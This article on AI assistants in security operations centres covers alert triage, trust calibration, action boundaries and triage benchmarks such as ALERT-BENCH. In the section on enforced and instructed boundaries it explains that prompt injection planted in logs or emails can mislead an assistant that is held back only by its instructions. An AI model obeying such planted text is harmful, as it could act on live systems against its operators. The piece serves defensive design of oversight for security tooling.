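# Calibrating analyst trust in AI security recommendations without granting the system production access

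## What does an AI assistant do in a security operations centre, and what is an action boundary?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, which are short automatic notices that something has matched a detection rule, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a file that resembles known malware. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the organisation's security logs, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. Many SOCs now also use AI assistants, built on large language models, that investigate alerts and recommend responses. Whoever installs such an assistant has to set an action boundary, which separates what the assistant may do itself from what a person must decide or carry out.

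### How a SOC handles an alert

SOCs usually sort their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which tier 1 does the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. Alert triage means deciding whether an alert is benign and can be closed, or needs further investigation. The analyst gathers evidence from several systems, reaches a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious), and then closes the alert or escalates it to a colleague. Closing a malicious alert by mistake is more serious than escalating a benign one, which takes up a colleague's time. A closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*), so the attack can continue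 unseen.

Most alerts are benign, and usually the detection rule has worked as intended. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security practitioners reported that most of their false alarms were really "benign triggers", meaning true alarms explained by legitimate behaviour. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java fires correctly on a machine where the organisation knowingly keeps an old version to support a legacy system. An analyst cannot see that reason in the alert, so someone has to know the organisation well enough to recognise it.

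The best public measurement of how rare real attacks are comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois received between 2018 and 2022. The SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 0.01% were linked to an attack that succeeded. The base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, is therefore about one in ten thousand if only successful attacks count, and more than one in four if failed attempts count too. A bank would see a different mix, because this research network was unusually open, with legitimate users connecting from anywhere in the world, and the data leave out alerts from individual computers.

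A low base rate of real attacks makes alerts hard to sort, whether a person or a program does it. If ten of 100,000 alerts belong to successful attacks, a tool that flags all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,010 alerts, of which roughly one in a hundred is real. A tool that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every attack, so overall accuracy means very little in this field.

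### How many alerts nobody looks at

Recent figures for ordinary companies come mostly from surveys that sellers of AI for SOCs paid for, and they vary widely. A Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with seven staff to handle them and 37% investigated, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), by a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells a similar platform, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, with 28% uninvestigated in the average organisation. Its 250 respondents reported their own figures, as Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) notes. A third seller, Dropzone AI, found that 55% of alerts are never investigated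 and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate them all, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), from the training organisation SANS, similarly reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations.

These numbers are imprecise. If seven people investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts, each handles about 230 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Kohgadai's respondents, however, said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. The two groups cannot mean the same thing by "investigate", and they probably count alerts differently too. The numbers still support a rough estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of alerts get no proper look. Hiring would not obviously close this gap, because SANS calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would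 need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

This creates an opening for AI assistants, which SOCs have adopted quickly. In SANS's 2026 survey, summarised in Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### One case, from login to recommendation

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of such an assistant at work. Two doctoral students joined the SOC of a large university as tier-1 analysts during a study of about fourteen months. They noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying addresses and names by hand from one system to another, and little of it deciding what the evidence meant. So they built an assistant, the Companion, to gather the evidence. Experienced analysts could use it on live alerts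 during the last four months of the study.

This example is invented, but its second alert copies a real one that Banstola and colleagues published in redacted form. An employee's account logs in from a country where she has never logged in before. Half an hour later, a network sensor reports that a machine inside the organisation has connected to a trycloudflare.com address that begins with four common words joined by hyphens. Addresses like this belong to Cloudflare tunnels, a free service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. Developers use these tunnels to show each other their work, but some attackers use them to send commands to computers they have broken into.

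The analyst hands the second alert to the assistant, which works through a chain of look-ups:

1. It checks the outside address with threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious sites. Nothing comes back, which proves little, since thousands of people share the same tunnel service.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal network address that made the connection at that minute.
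3. Network addresses pass from device to device, so it looks up which device held this one at the time. It was a laptop.
4. It looks up the laptop's registered owner, who turns out to be the employee with the strange login.
5. It goes back to the SIEM for her recent logins, and for anything else the laptop did that morning.

The fifth query depended on the answer to the fourth, so no one could have written it in advance. Language-model agents suit this work because they alternate between working out what information is still missing and calling a tool to fetch it, whereas an older automated script would run the same fixed steps each time.

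The assistant then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with its findings, the evidence for them, a verdict and a proposed action. Here the verdict might be "malicious" and the proposed action to isolate the laptop from the network and disable the account. The verdict and proposed action together are the recommendation. For a benign alert, the proposed action is usually to do nothing.

The recommendation could easily be wrong. The employee may be at a conference, showing a colleague a prototype. In the university study, analysts closed 15 tunnel alerts as benign after the Companion had marked them uncertain. They knew that students there set up tunnels all the time, which the Companion could not have learned from any of its tools. So far, the assistant has only read data. Isolating the laptop would cut a possibly innocent person off from her work, and leaving it alone might leave an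 intruder with access all morning. What happens next depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

### Four levels of permission

| Level | What the assistant does about the laptop | Who changes the live system | Production access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports | Writes in its report that someone should isolate it | The analyst, with the analyst's own tools | No |
| Prepares an action | Also fills in the isolation command, ready to run | The analyst, who runs the command | No |
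| Executes after approval | Isolates the laptop once the analyst approves | The assistant | Yes |
| Executes alone within limits | Isolates the laptop and then informs the analyst, if the limits allow this for laptops | The assistant | Yes |

Production access is permission to change live systems, for example to isolate a computer, disable an account or block traffic. An assistant that only reads and reports does not have this access, and neither does one that prepares an action for a person to execute. To the analyst, preparing an action can look identical to executing one after approval, since both may end in a single click. When the assistant only prepares the action, the click runs a command under the analyst's own account, and the assistant could not run it alone. When the assistant executes the action, it already has permission to isolate machines, and only the approval step prevents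 it from doing so on its own.

The table does not cover closing alerts. Closing an alert changes no live system, so an assistant can do it unsupervised and still, strictly speaking, have no production access. But closed alerts often get no further attention, so an attack can still do damage if the assistant closes its alert by mistake. The Companion could not close tickets. A SOC that describes its assistant as "read-only" should say whether that includes the alert queue.

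Among the organisations in Kohgadai's survey that already run AI in the SOC, 13% limit it to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions that a human then executes, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend that to medium-risk actions. None grants it full unsupervised autonomy. By the definition above, about 57% withhold production access, but the published breakdown has no separate category for execution after approval, so the 44% may include some organisations where the AI executes actions after one-click approval.

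Product settings do not always match the four levels. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* distinguishes full automation, where its Defender product takes remedial action without approval, from semi-automation, where only some actions wait for approval. Microsoft says elsewhere that the semi-automatic setting still allows "automatic attack disruption" (automated containment of an attack in progress) without manual approval, so a SOC that chooses it cannot rely on a person approving every action. The company recommends full automation. Government advice for AI agents in general is more cautious. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, published guidance with five partner agencies at home and abroad. According to TechInformed, it calls for human approval of actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse.

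Other scales grade how independently the system works. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, each with a role for the human and a threshold of trust. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, match four types of agent to a scale they adapt from aviation and self-driving cars. What the system is permitted to do matters more here, because an assistant can run a long investigation without supervision and still be unable to change anything.

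### Enforced and instructed boundaries

A SOC can draw the same boundary in two ways. One is an instructed boundary, which is a sentence in the assistant's instructions, such as "never isolate a computer without asking". The assistant can still isolate a computer, so the boundary holds only as long as the language model follows the instruction. The model may misread the situation or be misled by prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in data the assistant will read, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. The assistant reads a lot of text written by attackers in logs, web addresses and emails.

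An enforced boundary holds whatever the model decides. One way to build it is through credentials: the assistant logs in to the SIEM and other systems with read-only accounts, so those systems refuse any change it attempts. Another is to give the assistant a fixed set of tools and no means of acting outside them. The Companion worked this second way. It could call only functions that its builders had set up in advance, a checker tested the form of every request, and every function only retrieved information. Twice during the study it made an invalid call, once by giving an internet address to a tool that expects a domain name and once by using the wrong name for a tool. Both calls failed. Banstola and colleagues write that a bad run results in "a wasted investigation". Adding a single function that runs whatever command the model writes would remove this protection, unless that function's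 credentials were read-only.

The university's analysts could freely rewrite the Companion's instructions, and about half of the 108 tickets in the study ran under instructions that an analyst had written. This would have been alarming if the action boundary had been set by those instructions, since anyone tidying up the wording might have deleted it. It hardly mattered in this study because the instructions could change only what the Companion wrote. When one analyst told it to change its report to "block trycloudflare", for example, the wording of the report could change, but the Companion could not block anything.

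Approval steps can also be either enforced or instructed. An approval is enforced if the isolation system will not act until it receives a person's sign-off, and instructed if the assistant has only been told to ask first, even if the interface shows an approval button. A later section covers how much protection an enforced boundary gives in practice and what gets past it.

### Trust before the power to act

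Trust here means an analyst's expectation that the assistant's recommendations are right. It is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is on the kind of case at hand, and the next section covers how to measure that match. Reliance is what the analyst does with a recommendation, regardless of how much they trust it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself.

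The central problem is that analysts can learn how far to trust an assistant only by watching it handle many cases, including some that it gets wrong. If the assistant can already act during that period, its mistakes affect real accounts and machines. If it has no production access, analysts see its mistakes in a draft report, where they do little harm as long as someone catches them.

The delay gives intruders time to spread. Kohgadai cites a CrowdStrike estimate that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they enter, while his respondents report that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up. An assistant that could isolate the laptop at once might stop an attack that a person would reach too late. Kohgadai has a product to sell, but the mismatch does not depend on the exact figures.

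The most important experience, seeing how an assistant handles a real attack, also comes slowly. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million alerts from a SOC whose records for the same years held 11 successful attacks, roughly one every four or five months. The network alerts could not have revealed four of them. An analyst there could have worked with an assistant for three months, agreed with it on thousands of benign alerts, and never seen how it handled a real intrusion.

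## What makes an analyst's trust calibrated, and how can it be measured?

To check whether trust is calibrated, a SOC needs to know what its analysts expect of the assistant and how often the assistant is right. Ordinary ticket records usually show only the final verdict. Researchers studied the same problem in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

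### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do. For an alert about a Cloudflare tunnel, trustworthiness is how often the assistant's verdicts on such alerts are right, and trust is how often the analyst expects them to be right. Reliance is what the analyst does, such as closing the alert without checking it.

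Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. In Lee and See's account, people form beliefs about a system from experience, reputation and gossip. Those beliefs shape their trust, which shapes their intention to rely on the system, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An analyst may trust the assistant but ignore its report because checking the alert by hand is quicker, or distrust it but follow the report at the end of a shift because she has no time to do anything else.

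Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for the two kinds of error, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where reliance is unwarranted. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers that could have improved their work. In a SOC, misuse might mean closing the alert for a real attack because the assistant marked it benign. Disuse might mean repeating by hand every look-up that the assistant has already done correctly. This repetition takes time away from other alerts, some of which may be attacks, so disuse may be less safe than it seems.

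### Why trust has to be specific

An analyst's trust can be right on average but wrong for each kind of alert. Suppose an assistant is right about 99% of malware alerts and 61% of tunnel alerts, the two kinds are equally common, and the analyst expects 80% on both. She will waste time checking malware verdicts and follow too many tunnel verdicts. She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means trusting each function of a system according to how well the system performs it. They also describe resolution, which is how far trust rises and falls with capability. Her trust has no resolution because it stays at 80% for both kinds of alert.

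Analysts also need to trust malicious and benign verdicts to different degrees, because attacks are so rare. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, an assistant might mark 90 of the attacks as malicious, along with 5% of the benign alerts (495). Only about 15% of its 585 malicious verdicts would be right, compared with 99.9% of its 9,415 benign verdicts. Even so, the ten wrong benign verdicts would mean that it missed 10% of the attacks.

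Analysts may rely on the assistant most in the cases where it makes the most errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of how people follow automated advice, describes two opposite effects of task difficulty. People who find a task hard may depend more on the automation, even when they would do better alone. But the automation also makes more errors on hard cases, and people who notice those errors may depend on it less. In a SOC, the second effect is probably weaker, because analysts seldom find out that an alert was wrongly closed.

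Reliability also changes over time. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, points out that users, infrastructure and attackers' tactics all change, so an assistant that did well in spring may do worse in autumn. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for trust that keeps up with such changes. Attackers can also manipulate analysts' trust, for example by flooding a SOC with false alerts until analysts stop paying attention, or by behaving in ways that lead the assistant to produce reassuring explanations.

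With ten kinds of alert and two kinds of verdict, the assistant has twenty separate track records, and an analyst may see only a handful of cases in some of them. A SOC has to group alerts coarsely enough that analysts can learn something about each group, but finely enough that the assistant's reliability is similar within it.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when the analyst follows correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Final verdicts alone cannot show whether she does. If she and the assistant both judge an alert benign, and it is benign, she may have followed the advice or may never have needed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to commit to an answer, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They count only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the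 advice, and calculate two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps the correct answer.

Here is an invented batch of 100 alerts, each judged as attack or no attack. The analyst never changes a verdict that the assistant agrees with.

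| Analyst's first verdict | Assistant's verdict | Alerts | Analyst's final verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **84** |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.60. The assistant raised her score from 70 to 84, but it was right on 24 + 60 = 84 alerts by itself. She corrected six of its mistakes and rejected six of its correct verdicts, so the pair did no better than the assistant alone.

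Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This analyst falls just short because she scores 84 with the AI's help, which only equals the better of the two solo scores. One more switch to correct advice would have been enough. Perfect judgement about when to switch would have brought her to 94, since she and the AI were both wrong on the other six alerts. The standard is demanding, and a SOC may have reasons to keep a person in charge even when the pair only equals the better solo score. Schemmer and colleagues allow for this by treating the two measures as a scale on which legal or ethical requirements could set different targets.

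A SOC needs to measure both how often analysts accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because one can change without the other. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. People who saw only the AI's answer switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. When the AI's answer also highlighted the words behind it, switching rose to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, while resistance stayed about the same at 69%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice.

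A combined score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% of the time with explanations, 40.0% without). That improvement would not have helped a SOC worried about analysts accepting bad verdicts.

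An older measure ignores the analyst's first verdict and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies. In the example above, the assistant was wrong on 16 alerts and the analyst ended up agreeing with it on 10 of them, so her over-reliance rate by this measure is 63%. But on six of those ten, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. For those six, she needs better training or better evidence, and a warning not to trust the assistant too much would do little to help.

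The two measures are harder to use in a live SOC than in a laboratory. Someone has to know the right answer, which is one reason to use seeded cases, which are test alerts with known answers. The analyst also has to investigate before seeing the assistant's report, which uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save, so a SOC would normally do this only for a sample. Having to commit to a verdict first may also change the behavior being measured, by making analysts rely on the assistant more sensibly than they usually do. Raees and Papangelis list techniques that force people to think for themselves among those that improved reliance. The figures from these experiments do not transfer directly to analysts, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people.

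### What a missed attack costs

Both measures give every mistake the same weight, which a SOC cannot do. Suppose the six mistakes the analyst corrected were attacks the assistant had marked benign, and the six correct verdicts she rejected were benign alerts she investigated unnecessarily. If a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, she prevented 300 units of harm and caused six. If she had instead corrected six false alarms and dismissed six real attacks, she would have prevented six units and caused 300, but her score would still be 84.

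The same ratio determines how sure an analyst should be before closing an alert. Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Treating the alert as an attack wastes F if it turns out to be benign, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Closing it costs M if it turns out to be an attack, so the expected cost is p × M. Treating it as an attack is cheaper when

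p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula with a ratio of 10 to 1, which gives about 9%.

If an alert warrants investigation above a 2% chance of an attack, an analyst should not close it on a verdict of "benign, 95% sure", which leaves a 5% chance. She should also investigate every alert that an assistant calls malicious, even when most of those verdicts are wrong. The assistant that gave 585 malicious verdicts was wrong on about 85% of them, but the remaining 15% chance of an attack is still far above the threshold. Calibrated trust can therefore mean investigating a malicious verdict that she expects to be wrong.

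The meaning of a false alarm, and therefore the threshold, depends on the action. The 2% threshold applies to choosing between investigating an alert and closing it, where a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. Isolating a payment server by mistake might do half as much harm as missing an attack on it, which would raise the threshold to one in three.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. An organisation may only be able to guess M, but the guess can be rough, since M-to-F ratios between 20 and 100 to 1 all put the threshold between about 1% and 5%. F is harder to estimate. In an overloaded SOC, each investigation leaves another alert unread, so the cost of a false alarm has to account for the chance that the unread alert was an attack.

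Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the threshold on a public set of recorded network traffic, without analysts, and report that it cut the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with fixed rules. One of those rules escalates only at 70% or above, to imitate analysts who wait for a high score. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses, so the direction of the result was largely predictable. The simulation shows how much a badly placed threshold can raise the cost of errors, but not whether analysts would use a better one.

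### The assistant's stated confidence

To use the threshold, an analyst needs an estimate of p, and the obvious place to get one is the confidence that the assistant attaches to its verdict. That confidence is calibrated if verdicts given at 90% turn out right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Checking it means grouping past verdicts by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The figures in this table are invented to show the method:

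| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Observed accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62% | +2 points |
| 80% | 200 | 74% | −6 points |
| 90% | 300 | 80% | −10 points |
| 99% | 400 | 91% | −8 points |

This assistant is overconfident almost everywhere. Averaging the size of the differences, weighted by the number of verdicts, gives an expected calibration error of 7.6 percentage points. The bottom row would worry a SOC most. If benign verdicts at 99% confidence were right 99% of the time, the chance of an attack would be 1%, which is below the 2% threshold, and the analyst could close the alert. If they are right only 91% of the time, the chance is 9% and she should investigate.

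Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct, given enough past cases with known outcomes. Engineers fit a curve that converts the model's stated probability into the observed frequency, so that the interface shows 91% where the model produced 99%. Chowdhury and Tanvir do this for both of their detection models. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate, but it does not make the assistant any better at telling attacks from benign activity. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 belongs to a successful attack, an assistant that gave every alert a 0.01% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help analysts decide which alerts to investigate.

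An analyst's trust is calibrated when her expectations of the assistant match what happens. This differs from calibrated confidence, which means that the assistant's stated probabilities match what happens. If she has learned that recommendations marked "99%" are right about nine times in ten, her trust is well calibrated even though the assistant's confidence is not. Accurate percentages won't persuade an analyst who has stopped believing the assistant, and *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* warns that one conspicuous failure can lead to long-lasting disuse.

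### Why agreement rates and questionnaires are not enough

The easiest thing for a SOC to count is how often analysts end up agreeing with the assistant. In the example of 100 alerts, the analyst's final verdict matched the assistant's on 88. Two colleagues who started from the same first verdicts could match it exactly as often, with very different results:

| Analyst | Switches to correct advice | Switches to wrong advice | Final agreement | Final verdicts right |
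|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst above | 18 of 24 | 4 of 10 | 88% | 84 |
| A more discerning colleague | 22 of 24 | 0 of 10 | 88% | 92 |
| A less discerning colleague | 12 of 24 | 10 of 10 | 88% | 72 |

All three changed their minds 22 times, so counting switches would not separate them either. Raees and Papangelis found each of these two counts in eight of the 22 studies they reviewed, and conclude that neither shows whether reliance was appropriate. Low base rates also inflate agreement. If an analyst and an assistant each marked 99% of alerts benign at random, they would agree about 98% of the time without reading any of them.

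The override rate has the same flaw, since it is one minus the agreement rate. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues note that people who cannot judge whether a recommendation is correct will override good advice as well as follow bad advice, so frequent overrides don't necessarily show careful oversight. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* proposes recording the analyst's reasons along with each override. This is more useful than counting overrides, because a reason such as "students set up tunnels here all the time" identifies context the assistant lacks.

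Questionnaires measure trust more directly, by asking people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale, but the ratings predict behaviour poorly. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier experiments in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following AI advice, but this still means the scores account for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI systems for hallucinations and shallow reasoning but still relied on them heavily.

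Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, researchers made an automated aid gradually more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. People depended on the aid more as it improved and less as it worsened, but their trust ratings did not change. Ratings had changed in an earlier experiment, and the researchers suspect the results differed because they asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice. If so, a SOC that measures reliance by asking analysts for an answer before and after they see the advice may alter the trust ratings it collects.

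A high score on a scale of complacency towards automation does not identify careless analysts. Lee and See describe an experiment in which high scorers caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A manager who used such a scale to decide whom to supervise more closely would have picked the wrong people.

A better question is, "Of the next 100 tunnel alerts that the assistant marks benign, how many will turn out to be attacks?" The forecast is specific to one kind of alert and verdict, and the SOC can later compare it with the real count. If the analyst expects one attack and there are five, she trusts the assistant too much on those alerts. If the threshold for investigating an alert is a 2% chance of attack, she has also been closing alerts that she should have investigated.

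## How often are AI security recommendations right, and how do they fail?

Published tests give very different answers because they set AI models very different tasks. ALERT-BENCH, built by Tsegai and colleagues, is the test closest to alert triage. With the same language model, five common assistant designs missed between 40% and 70% of attack alerts, while the researchers' own design missed 3%.

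### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues used four days of logs from a network under attack, with the attacker's steps labelled. They replayed the logs in order through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were benign. The assistant received one alert at a time and chose what else to look up, such as other alerts from the same machine or all records for a user. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert.

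All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed, of 225 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next | 116 | 51.6% |
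| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions that check its verdict | 158 | 70.2% |

More work did not produce better verdicts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and did worst.

Direct-Prompt's errors would also have been hard for an analyst to notice. Its published scores imply only about one false alarm, so nearly every alert it escalated was a real attack. An analyst who saw only the escalated alerts would have thought it excellent. Its other mistakes were among the alerts it closed, about 8% of which were attacks. That is well above the 2% threshold calculated earlier, so an analyst could not safely have left those alerts closed.

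Most of the missed attacks were detectable with the model and search tools that all five designs shared. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one design caught each of the other 199.

### Why the designs missed attacks

The assistants often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result shows only that nothing matched the query, which may have covered the wrong hour or address. Across the five designs, the assistants dismissed an alert 1,148 times without finding any records, and 18.4% of those alerts were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no safer than closing alerts at random. The link between empty searches and dismissals is only a correlation, since some attacks may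 be both hard to search for and hard to judge. Only about a third of the missed attacks (211 of 602) were dismissed without any records; in the rest, the assistant had found at least one and still dismissed the alert.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the assistant had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting those it had already read. Self-Refine's review added a net 57 false alarms and six missed attacks, while Chain-of-Verification's added about as many false alarms but 54 missed attacks. Chain-of-Verification would therefore be far worse for a SOC that cares mainly about missed attacks.

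None of the five designs required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one, although dismissal should take more work because people may never look at the alert again. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

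### A design that makes dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work between three language-model agents and an ordinary program. It handles an alert as follows:

1. An agent called the Strategist reads the alert and decides what evidence to look for. The program runs each search and writes the result into a ledger that no agent can overwrite. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
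2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
3. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for claims that the ledger does not support, evidence that points the other way, and gaps that could change the verdict.
4. A third agent, the Judge, decides the case or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs either a positive benign explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

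One alert in the study reported a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven successful logins from one internal address in three minutes, inferred that this was too fast for a person, and recommended escalating the alert, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge dismissed the alert, which was benign.

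On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven attacks, or 3.1% of them. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, and only 0.7% of the alerts it closed were attacks. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds. AIDA searched about twice as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

The argument between the agents does not explain the lower miss rate. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always correctly, but every case was a benign alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the review stages reduced false alarms from five to one but required more than five times as much text.

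Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the Strategist investigates, and its instructions probably matter a lot. According to them, a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary escalation, and a scanning alert isn't benign just because searches find nothing, since the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The advice about scanning suits this test unusually well, because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from some form of scanning.

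### How far the ALERT-BENCH results carry

The main comparison uses a single attack scenario, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts come from two detection rules that fire when a web server rejects requests. No benign alert in the sample came from either rule. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. The assistants could not have known this, so the test still shows how they reason about evidence. But AIDA's 3.1% mostly measures how well it recognises web scanning. It missed all three alerts from a different kind of scan, and one of the two in which an attacker gained extra privileges.

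The results from a second scenario are somewhat reassuring. Of its 337 alerts, 20 (about 6%) were attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and AIDA caught 19 of them. With so few attacks, though, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Tsegai and colleagues did not run the five older designs on this scenario, so we can't tell whether it was easier.

Attacks also make up a far larger share of alerts in ALERT-BENCH than in the Illinois SOC, although the SOC would have counted many of ALERT-BENCH's scanning alerts as failed attempts. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 benign alerts (1.2%). When attacks are a small share of alerts, even that error rate would produce far more wrong escalations than right ones.

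### Tests of other security work

Most other benchmarks give the model a real attack and measure how well it explains or reconstructs the attack, which is closer to the work of a tier-2 analyst. They don't test whether the model can tell whether there is an attack.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, gave models logs of malware running on an isolated machine and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Models answered 23% to 34% of these questions correctly, and 43% to 53% of questions about published threat reports. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose every correct option and no wrong one, and random guessing would score below 2% on either test. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-5 or Claude 4. Deason and colleagues warn against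 reading the scores as a prediction of accuracy in a working SOC.

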